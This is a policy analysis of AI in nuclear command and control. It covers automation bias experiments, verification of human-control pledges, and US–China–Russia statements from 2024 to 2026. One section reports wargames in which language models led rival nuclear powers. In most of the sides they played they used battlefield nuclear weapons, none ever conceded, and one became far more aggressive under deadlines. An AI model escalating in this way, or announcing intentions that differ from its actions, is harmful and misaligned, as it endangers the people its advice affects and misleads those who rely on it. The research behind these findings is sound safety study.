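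In 2022, Long and Xu asked the nuclear powers to agree that people must strictly control the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Of the experts' proposals, this one is the closest to a later official commitment, Xi and Biden's 2024 affirmation of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the United States had already publicly promised human control in 2022, so the idea may not have come from Chinese scholars.

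Long and Xu's larger demand, a ban on AI in nuclear command systems, has not had the same success. Su and Yuan list avoiding AI in nuclear command among the approaches that "China has also suggested" to other powers, but the evidence they translate is Long and Xu's article, a proposal by two scholars rather than a Chinese government position.

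## Do American and Russian experts share the worry, and does the evidence bear it out?

American specialists also worry that people will trust machines too much, and several say so more directly than the Chinese writers do. Russian authors write more about human error than about misplaced trust in machines. Experiments give the worry some support, because people sometimes abandon a correct judgement when a machine disagrees with them. But the participants were members of the public and military cadets, not the officers who would handle a nuclear warning.

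### The American warnings

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, gave one of the fullest American accounts of this worry in a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association. He thinks governments can rule out automated launch fairly easily. He worries more about AI spread across the whole command system and the intelligence offices around it, where it could make leaders overconfident in what they think they know. He expects automation bias to be worst in a crisis, when officers are under stress, short of time and working from ambiguous reports. A small unnoticed error could then distort everything that followed.

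Leaders may also not know that AI shaped the information they receive, and an officer can't question a program without knowing it was used. Shanahan therefore wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI, such as a language model, has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. This would take little effort, though an office could easily lose the label when summarising another office's summary.

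Shanahan thinks language models outside nuclear command are a more immediate danger than they seem. He called the models of 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved since, but that could lead people to check them less. He also warns about AI agents, programs that can act across networks on their own, because it is much harder to enforce limits on an agent than to direct it to a task.

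His article is an argument rather than a study, and he offers no case in which AI misled a nuclear commander. He also wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. Seven months earlier, participants in a Washington workshop had broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of the American system, mainly early warning and signal processing. They counted rule-based programs as AI, which probably explains the difference.

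The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises that workshop, which 30 people from government, universities and think tanks attended on 27 February 2025. They discussed research showing that people will follow a machine's instructions even when they can see good reasons not to. Some feared that officers who relied on AI would lose their skills and panic if it failed. Participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command, and they wanted more psychological research on how people react to the way options are framed.

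They disagreed about who would trust AI most. Some thought national leaders, who tend to be older, would be slow to accept it. Others said leaders often accept it more readily than their subordinates do. If the second group is right, leaders would be the most likely to trust AI too much, and nobody can overrule them.

In their 2026 update, Scharre and Depp describe nuclear operations as a low priority in the Pentagon's AI work, although some projects continue, such as using AI to protect nuclear networks from cyberattack. American officers are therefore likely to form their habits with AI in conventional planning and intelligence work, and they may keep those habits if similar tools are later adopted in nuclear command.

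Washington has also promoted the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which urges states to train personnel to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. According to Shanahan, an early draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

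### Less worried, or less visible?

Russian military writing tends to present AI as a remedy for human weakness. In *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, Nadibaidze (2022) surveyed speeches, media reports and military journals. She found Russian authors arguing that AI would help operators decide, reduce the mental burden on soldiers and limit their mistakes. Their practical reasons included a shrinking pool of personnel, long borders and a much smaller defence budget than America's. She cites an article from the broadcaster RT with a headline about "providing humans with ready-made solutions", which a tired officer may well stop checking.

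The Russian doubts described earlier, about software errors and the limits of what a neural network can learn, mostly concern whether the machines are reliable. They could lead an officer to check the software more carefully, but they don't explain why an officer might fail to check it.

In its November 2023 survey of Russian thinking, the European Leadership Network found that military authors, who concentrate on technical questions, and arms control scholars, who concentrate on diplomacy, belong to separate communities that only occasionally overlap. Both may therefore overlook the psychology of the officer at the screen. The network describes many debates about AI and nuclear weapons as "infected with fears" of the worst case, such as an error or an attack on an AI system starting a war. It recommends that governments list and examine each of these fears, and learn from fields with more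 experience of auditing AI.

Concern about overtrust may really be less common in Russia. Nadibaidze judged that the Russian military was further ahead in automation and remotely controlled systems than in machine learning. Officers who work mainly with fixed-rule software have less reason to worry about conclusions that nobody can explain. Russian officials also stress the operator's failings, as Moscow did when it cited tiredness and prejudice in its reply to the UN.

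But outsiders have also studied Russian writing less closely. Nobody appears to have counted Russian articles on the subject as Saalman did with 904 Chinese ones, and the newer of the two Russian surveys dates from November 2023. Russian officers may discuss overtrust in classified journals or training courses. The published record supports the claim that Russian authors seldom write about overtrust, but it is weak evidence of how much Russian officers trust their machines.

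### What the experiments measured

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers. Each person had to decide from features such as wing shape whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10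 or 7 seconds.

In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They did so 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Skill at the task also mattered, as people who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

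When the adviser was described as well tested, people followed the human analyst most often, but when it was described as still in testing, they followed the AI more than the human. They apparently trusted unfinished software more than a person still in training, which is worrying for any military that fields software early.

These percentages include every changed answer, even those in which the AI corrected a mistake, so they are not error rates. They show who is easily persuaded by a machine, but they are only indirect evidence of who trusts it too much.

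### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with future officers and measured the errors directly. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these respondents with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

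| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two measures of following wrong advice use only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The estimate of 8.3 percent for cadets against 18.2 percent for civilians is more useful, because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. On either measure, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow a machine's wrong advice.

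Cadets also rightly gave more weight to well-tested advisers, changing their answers almost twice as often for them as for advisers that were not well tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The civilians in the comparison group barely reacted to the description of testing.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, which includes courses on working with AI, may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The academy selects its students, and the cadets were already better at recognising aircraft. They all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. A stronger test would compare cadets before and after the training.

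The figures for rejected advice, in which both groups seem to have turned down correct advice almost half the time, are probably misleading. According to the paper, they cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44 percent of them, would produce roughly 520 rounds with advice, and the paper's count is 516. If all 516 were disagreements, the AI would almost never have agreed with a cadet. If the count also includes rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer would be recorded as rejecting correct advice.

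The authors acknowledge that people may keep their answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about overtrust but weak evidence about distrust.

The experiment may also understate overtrust in a real warning centre, because it made the AI right or wrong at random, whereas a system in service would be right nearly every day for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a thousand correct reports has good reason to believe the next one, even if it is wrong.

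### Distrusting a sound machine

In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The passengers might have survived if the crew had trusted the system more.

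By contrast, two accidents with the Patriot air defence system in 2003 involved reliance on faulty automation. Horowitz and Kahn describe how failures in its automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to favour the automated settings, so the cause was partly the organisation's rules rather than any individual's psychology. Kahn and colleagues write that procedures for using AI could likewise instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Teaching individual officers to be sceptical would not fix such a rule.

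Both errors could also occur in nuclear command. Petrov was right to doubt the Soviet satellite warning in 1983, but an officer who assumed every alarm was false would dismiss a real attack. Training officers only to distrust machines could replace one error with the other. They need to know when a particular system is reliable, and the cadets' response to the description of testing suggests that people can learn to use such information.

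This supports the case for well-tested AI. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought it could offset human bias by giving leaders a more balanced analysis. Despite his warnings, Shanahan writes that AI will match or exceed people in more national security tasks and that humans will always be "highly fallible". The workshop's participants were least worried about AI in tasks with clear measures of success, real data and time for a person to check the result. Maintenance fits that description well, unlike advising a president during an attack.

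Accuracy and overtrust need separate attention, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and officers follow the wrong advice 10 percent of the time, making 10 mistakes. A better program gives wrong advice in only 10 cases, but officers have come to rely on it and follow its wrong advice 60 percent of the time. They make only 6 mistakes, even though they trust the program far too much.

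The better program is safer only while it stays accurate. If an unfamiliar crisis made it wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, officers with the same habits would make 60 mistakes.

### Language models playing national leaders

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games at King's College London between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, and the games lasted 329 turns in all.

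The models led rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

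Press coverage of the study centred on a figure of 95 percent, but accounts differ on what it measures. In Payne's paper, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in at least nuclear signalling, such as alerts, posturing or demonstrations. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* likewise refers to threats of nuclear strikes. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies the figure to actual use, reporting that at least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts the share of games with such use at about 75 percent.

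The last two figures can both be right if they count different things. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of its game against itself. Payne reports that Claude crossed the threshold of battlefield nuclear use in 86 percent of them, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. That makes 32 of 42 sides, or 76 percent. The number of games with nuclear use could be anywhere from 16 to 21, depending on how often both sides of a game crossed the threshold. Payne's statement that such weapons were used in "almost all games", quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), fits the upper end of that range.

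All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because an accident escalated choices that were already extreme. No model used any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

These results don't show what would happen if a model advised a human leader, because no human took part. A president could reject the advice, ask for other options or consult a general. To test overtrust, researchers would have to give people advice from a model, make some of it dangerously wrong, and compare their decisions with those of people who got none.

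The design of the games also shaped the models' behaviour. The prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which may explain some of the erratic play. The game kept score of territory, and every match ended with a winner. Payne had no human players for comparison, so his games can't show whether people would have been more careful. In a 2024 study that he cites, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

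One of Payne's findings does bear on trust. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of the sides it played. In games with a deadline, it used them every time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Still, officers who had worked with such a model in unhurried exercises would have found it cautious. They might then trust its advice in a crisis, when it had become much more aggressive.

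### What nobody has tested

The experiments leave out most of what would make a nuclear warning difficult. The online survey's seven-second limit put participants under real time pressure, but they risked nothing by being wrong. They also worked alone, while nuclear warnings pass through teams in which one person's confidence can influence the rest. The "AI" was a label attached to a recommendation and, unlike a language model, could not explain itself, answer questions or argue. The results therefore don't show whether a fluent explanation would have persuaded more of the cadets.

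West Point cadets will become junior army officers, not the experienced staff of a missile warning centre. Older officers may know more about false alarms, or they may have spent years with equipment that was nearly always right. The evidence on Russia and China is even thinner, because it comes from surveys of civilians in their cities and does not cover how their officers are trained.

Neither aircraft experiment measured errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer. This is a serious gap for early warning, where software could filter out a real launch as sunlight and leave the officer with no alert to accept or reject. Testing for that error would mean showing officers raw sensor data without an alert and recording how often they noticed the missile.

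Governments may have run such tests in secret, but the American workshop's call for more psychological research suggests that its participants, some of them from government, did not know of enough such tests. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, a workshop report for the European Leadership Network, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) also describe the effect of new technologies on nuclear decisions as a neglected area of risk. A useful study would put serving warning officers through long exercises with the software they use on duty. The software would have to be right for weeks and then fail, with no notice to the officers.

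## What have the three governments agreed together, and could it be checked?

The United States, China and Russia have made no joint promise about AI in nuclear command. The closest thing to one is a sentence that President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in November 2024, without Russia. In Shenzhen in November 2026, the three presidents issued a declaration that covers nuclear risks but does not mention AI. The next day the American treasury secretary described a broader agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI, but Chinese accounts of the meeting do not confirm it. Neither the 2024 sentence nor the agreement he described came with a way to check compliance.

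### From an American appeal to the Lima statement

In May 2024 the United States publicly asked China and Russia to promise that people would keep control of nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had already done. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that month. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, observers did not think the talks had touched on nuclear decisions.

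China had long resisted arms talks and was reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons at all, despite months of pressure from Washington. The two governments briefly resumed official talks, but these stalled, and a senior American official complained publicly that Beijing had responded little. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads, compared with more than 1,700 deployed by each of the United States and Russia, and expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Talks about warhead numbers would have drawn attention to this growth. A promise about who decides to use the weapons would not require China to reveal or limit anything, which may help explain why Beijing accepted one.

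Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House wrote afterwards that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It added that they had stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Asia Financial reports that an official Chinese summary also included the point about nuclear decisions. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step.

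In the White House's wording, the leaders "affirmed the need" for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is weaker than promising to maintain it. For other military uses of AI, they called only for prudence. Only the call for prudence covers a program that assesses an attack or ranks a president's options.

Some readers have since read the sentence more broadly. Zhou Bo, the retired PLA senior colonel who had warned about false alarms, wrote shortly before the Shenzhen summit that Biden had agreed to keep human participation compulsory in nuclear command and control systems. Those systems include warning and communications, which the 2024 sentence does not cover. Zhou's article, the South China Morning Post's *Атака на одного — атака на всех* ("An attack on one is an attack on all", 2026), is in Russian translation, which may have blurred his wording. But if a specialist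 can read the pledge this broadly, officials in the two capitals may also disagree about what it covers.

### The United Nations and the Washington summit

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Governments voted on it, so its adoption does not mean that the three agreed. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and Russia made their promises of human involvement in separate national reports, in different words, and neither made a commitment to the other.

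Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Washington in late September 2026. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only machines that surpass people.

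China's foreign ministry said the two governments had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This would be closer to nuclear command than the incident channel, because the two sides could use a military hotline to ask about a suspected missile launch. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

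At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development*). He was speaking about AI in general. Trump was less interested in limits. In a post that day, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as his guardrail. He later told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes", adding, "I'm not looking to open it up."

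Trump's reluctance to share and the choice of officials both make the dialogue harder to use for nuclear matters. China's commerce ministry said that its senior trade negotiators had held the first AI talks with the Americans, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has been the leading American voice on the dialogue. Trade officials can discuss commercial models and chips, but they are unlikely to know what software a missile warning centre uses or to have permission to talk about it.

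In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI (Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)). He also expected them to warn each other directly of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

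### The three presidents in Shenzhen

About a week before the APEC summit in Shenzhen, the South China Morning Post reported that officials from all three countries were discussing AI in nuclear weapons, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the talks focused on areas where agreement was possible, particularly AI in nuclear command and control. Working groups had discussed AI in critical weapon systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. The source said China saw progress on nuclear matters as a way to steady its relations with Washington.

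AI was a sensible subject for three-way talks because a rule that people must decide on nuclear use would apply in the same way to all three countries, however many warheads they have. China rejects trilateral cuts because the United States and Russia each have several thousand warheads, far more than it does. Zhou cites an estimate of 600 Chinese warheads at the end of 2025 and says the other two countries still hold almost 90 percent of the world's total.

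Trump, Xi and Putin met on 19 November and released a four-point declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Three points deal with UN reform, refined fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and wrote that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

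The joint statement that the newspaper's source had expected appeared, but it did not mention AI. The source may have exaggerated how much the officials had discussed AI, or the officials may have failed to agree on it. They may also have left it for the promised dialogue, which is broad enough to include it. The presidents set no date for that dialogue.

Their sentence on nuclear war dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it. The five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022. Before the summit, Zhou had described repeating it as the simplest step the three could take. He had also proposed four steps that the declaration leaves out: sharing lists of nuclear sites that nobody should attack, banning tests of anti-satellite weapons, notifying one another of missile launches and setting rules for AI in nuclear command.

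Reactions were mostly unenthusiastic. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but asked for action on disarmament. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep in touch at working level, so officials could still take up the subject. Two days later, the Communist Party newspaper Global Times argued in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that trilateral nuclear negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage. Beijing can hold that view and still join a dialogue, because a dialogue need not end in limits on weapons.

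### What did Trump and Xi agree about military AI?

Trump and Xi also met separately on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he spoke of "minimum guardrails" and said the two had not defined them. At the White House the next day, he promised "joint guardrails", a change from his position in September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no announcement of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

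Bessent was more specific in a CNBC interview on 20 November. By his account, Trump and Xi had agreed on a role for people in "any military decisions that SI makes", in which they would always take part. He said the two had also agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Asked how this fitted with competition over AI, he said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

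These three versions differ in scope. In the first, a person takes part in every military decision that AI makes, which could include a drone's choice of target. The other two cover only "major" actions, and the last covers only their launch, so a general could satisfy it by approving an air campaign and then letting software choose every target. Bessent was answering questions on television, so his wording may be looser than whatever the presidents discussed.

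Bessent's account is also weaker than the 2024 sentence in one respect, because a person can be "involved" without having "control", as when an officer just presses "confirm". But his version also covers conventional war, where both armed forces are adopting AI faster. Nuclear use would surely count as a major military action, but he did not mention it in connection with the agreement.

The Chinese account is much more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, printed Bessent's and Xinhua's versions side by side without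 remarking on the difference.

| Statement | What it covers | What people must do | Does it link AI to nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control it | Yes |
| Xi in Washington, September 2026 | The development of AI | Control it | No |
| Three presidents, 19 November 2026 | Nuclear risks and proliferation | Nothing specific to AI | No |
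| Xi in Shenzhen, as Xinhua reported him | AI in general | Control it | No |
| Bessent, 20 November 2026 | Military decisions, or "major" ones | Be involved | Not by name |

Xi had used almost the same phrase about human control in Washington two months earlier, which suggests he was repeating China's standard language in Shenzhen. If so, Bessent may have applied a general remark to military decisions. Or the presidents may have discussed military decisions and Beijing chose not to publish it. China has already accepted human control of nuclear use, but a rule for all major military actions would affect the PLA's plans for intelligentized warfare, so its leaders might prefer to keep the wording vague.

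The White House appeared content with Bessent's version. Its Rapid Response 47 account posted the clip on the day of the interview. But according to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) article for The Epoch Times, the White House did not answer a request for further comment on the agreement before publication. In the remarks quoted there, Trump talks about "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but not about military decisions. A president's words carry more authority than a treasury secretary's, and Bessent has no role in commanding nuclear forces.

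TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. They would still have to settle which operations are "major" and how much a person must do. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which may give them a place to do this.

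### Why a pledge of human control is hard to verify

Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit a missile base and count the warheads on a missile they chose. Satellites can photograph silos and bombers without anyone's permission. A pledge of human control is harder to check in these ways because it concerns how people and software would behave in the few minutes of a launch decision that may never happen.

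An inspector who visited a warning centre would see officers sitting at screens. The scene would look the same whether they examined each warning carefully or approved everything the software reported. The officers would also probably take more care than usual because they would know a foreigner was watching.

Inspecting the software would not prove compliance either, because an operator could load a different version after the inspector left, and satellites could not detect the change. An expert could read the rules of a fixed-rule program, but would have to test a machine learning model on many examples and could still miss one that would reveal a problem.

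Governments also have a good reason to refuse inspections. A rival that inspected a command system to confirm human control might also learn how to deceive or disable the system. That would make the rival more capable of a first strike, and for both sides this danger would outweigh the reassurance.

Inspectors with full access to the launch system would still miss much of what influences a leader, including any language model used by intelligence offices outside that system. A leader could also give permission to launch in advance, as with Perimeter, and still claim that a person had decided.

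Figures from exercises could help, but a government could publish true figures that mislead. Suppose officers correctly overrule a program in 2 of 100 cases. The published rate would be 2 percent whether the program was wrong only those two times and the officers caught every error, or it was wrong ten times and they missed eight.

A better test would plant errors in the program's advice and count how many the officers catch. If officers catch 20 out of 20, their true catch rate could still be as low as 86 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Catching 60 out of 60 would raise that lower limit to 95 percent. A military could learn a great deal about its own officers from such tests, but a foreign government would have to trust that nobody had told the officers where the errors were.

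### Making the pledge more specific

A more specific promise can be easier to check, though not always. The table lists some possible promises. The last two concern contacts between governments, which the other side can observe directly.

| Subject | A specific promise | What another government could check |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Separate software for satellites and radars; an officer can see the original data | Little, though a demonstration could show the arrangement |
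| Advice to leaders | A label on every assessment that AI helped to write | Almost nothing without access to secret papers |
| Target planning | An officer approves every change to a target list | Almost nothing |
| Launch orders | No machine learning on the network that carries them | Something, if inspectors could examine sample equipment |
| Missile tests | Notice before each launch | Nearly everything, with its own satellites and radars |
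| Serious incidents | A call within an agreed time | Whether the other side calls or answers, and how quickly |

The governments could define what a program may do at each step, whatever technology it uses. They would then not have to argue over whether a fixed-rule system counts as AI, let alone as "super intelligence". For example, a rule that no program may send a launch order without a person's approval would cover both a Soviet-era computer and a modern language model. Defining functions would also partly address Russia's complaint that states have not agreed on what a weapon with AI is, because they would no longer need to agree on that.

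Zhou proposes that the three powers ban fully autonomous algorithms that start nuclear strikes, limit AI to supporting roles in threat assessment, and develop common standards for protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The second proposal would still allow AI in threat assessment, where specialists most fear that people will trust it too much. To make it a real limit, the governments would have to define "supporting". They could, for example, require an officer to reach a judgement from the sensor data before seeing the program's.

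Bessent's speech offers a starting point for exchanging testing practices, although he was talking about advanced models before their release, and most of those models are commercial. Military officials could share how they design their tests and keep the results secret. They might explain how they test a warning program against a broken sensor or forged data, and whether they plant errors to see if officers notice.

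Such exchanges would not prove that anyone had carried out the tests. Their main benefit would be that one side might learn of a kind of failure it had never tested for. Every government would gain if a rival's warning system raised fewer false alarms. But a list of tests also shows what the testers left out, which an enemy could exploit. Officials could reduce this risk by discussing old accidents, such as the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, rather than current software. Trump's remark about not wanting to "open it up" suggests that even discussing old accidents would meet resistance in Washington.

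Engineers can separate launch systems from analytical AI with a link that lets data travel in only one direction. Sensor data could pass through the link to an analysis program, but nothing the program produced could enter the network that carries launch orders. An officer would have to read the analysis on one screen and act on a separate system.

This separation would stop a faulty program from sending an order and make it much harder for an intruder to send one through it. It would not protect against bad advice, because the officer could still believe a false report and act on it. It would also make the work somewhat slower and less convenient, so each generation of engineers would be tempted to connect the systems. Governments might be able to show one another a sample of the hardware without revealing their software, but they could not easily prove that no other connection existed.

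Zhou suggests that the three governments set up a hotline to prevent false nuclear alarms caused by AI and to exchange views on the limits of AI in nuclear operations. The September agreements would instead give Washington and Beijing a channel for AI incidents and a separate memorandum on military crises. A faulty warning program could cause an emergency that falls under both, and officers might lose several minutes working out whom to call unless someone settles that in advance.

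A denial over a hotline would also provide little reassurance, because a government that had launched an attack would deny it too. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a single alarm during a severe crisis meant a 91 percent chance of attack, or odds of about 10 to 1. Suppose the officers then telephone the other side, which denies having launched anything. If an innocent government would always deny it and an attacker would deny it nine times out of ten, the denial lowers the odds only to 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance of attack.

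Evidence that the officers can check themselves would help far more. Suppose the other side says the missile is a test and gives a launch time and flight path that match the radar track. If an innocent government is fifty times as likely as an attacker to provide such details, the chance of attack falls to about 17 percent. But this works only if there was a real missile, because if the program had mistaken sunlight for a launch, the other side would have no flight to describe and could only deny launching anything.

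Advance notice of a missile test works even better, because it arrives before the launch can raise an alarm. It is also easy to check, since the other side's satellites can detect whether a missile rises at the announced time. After many accurate notices, the other side's officers will have good reason to rely on the next one. Zhou writes that Russia already has such arrangements with both the United States and China. The United States and China have no standing agreement with each other, though he says they gave each other advance warning of missile tests in September and November 2024. If they made one, every pair among the three countries would have an agreement, which could lead to a single arrangement for all three.

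Zhou adds that such notices work only while governments use them to prevent accidental alarms. He argues that if the United States builds Golden Dome with weapons in orbit, advance notice could help it shoot the missile down, and the understanding would collapse. This objection applies more strongly to telling a rival a new missile's flight path than to giving the date and area of a routine test.

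### Is an unverifiable pledge worth having?

Most leaders have a reason to keep control of nuclear weapons whatever their rivals do, because a president who let a machine start a nuclear war would give up the most important decision of the office. They might still automate that decision if they feared that a rival was about to do so and would react faster. A pledge to keep the decision in human hands could reduce that fear.

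A simple game shows when this would work. Two governments each choose whether to keep people in control of launch or automate it. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for the government making the choice.

| Own choice | If the rival keeps people in control | If the rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in control | 3 | 0 |
| Automate | 2 | 1 |

Each government does best by copying the other. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will keep people in control, its expected payoff is 3*p* from doing the same and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from automating. Keeping people in control is therefore better when *p* is above one half. A pledge that raised each government's estimate of *p* from 40 to 60 percent would lead both to keep people in control, even without inspections.

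The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose automating against a rival that kept people in control were worth 4, because it gave a decisive advantage in speed. Each government would then gain by automating, regardless of what it expected the other to do. Both would break the pledge, and only verification could help. The first set of payoffs is more plausible for launch decisions, because a country whose weapons can survive a first strike would gain little by automating to fire a few minutes sooner, and would risk an accidental war.

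Even with the first set of numbers, a promise alone should not persuade a careful rival. A government that planned to automate would still want its rival to keep people in control, since it would get 2 instead of 1, so it would make the same promise as an honest government. Governments can make the promise more persuasive by doing something that would harm them if they were lying, such as admitting a false alarm or letting foreigners examine some equipment.

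A pledge can also influence people at home. An officer who objects to an automated system can point out that the president has promised otherwise, and a contractor who proposes one has to explain why the promise does not apply. Secret breaches may also become public. If an automated launch system had a 5 percent chance each year of being exposed by a leak, a spy or an accident, the chance over ten years would be about 40 percent. Its discovery would be alarming even without a pledge, but with one it would also show that the government had broken its word.

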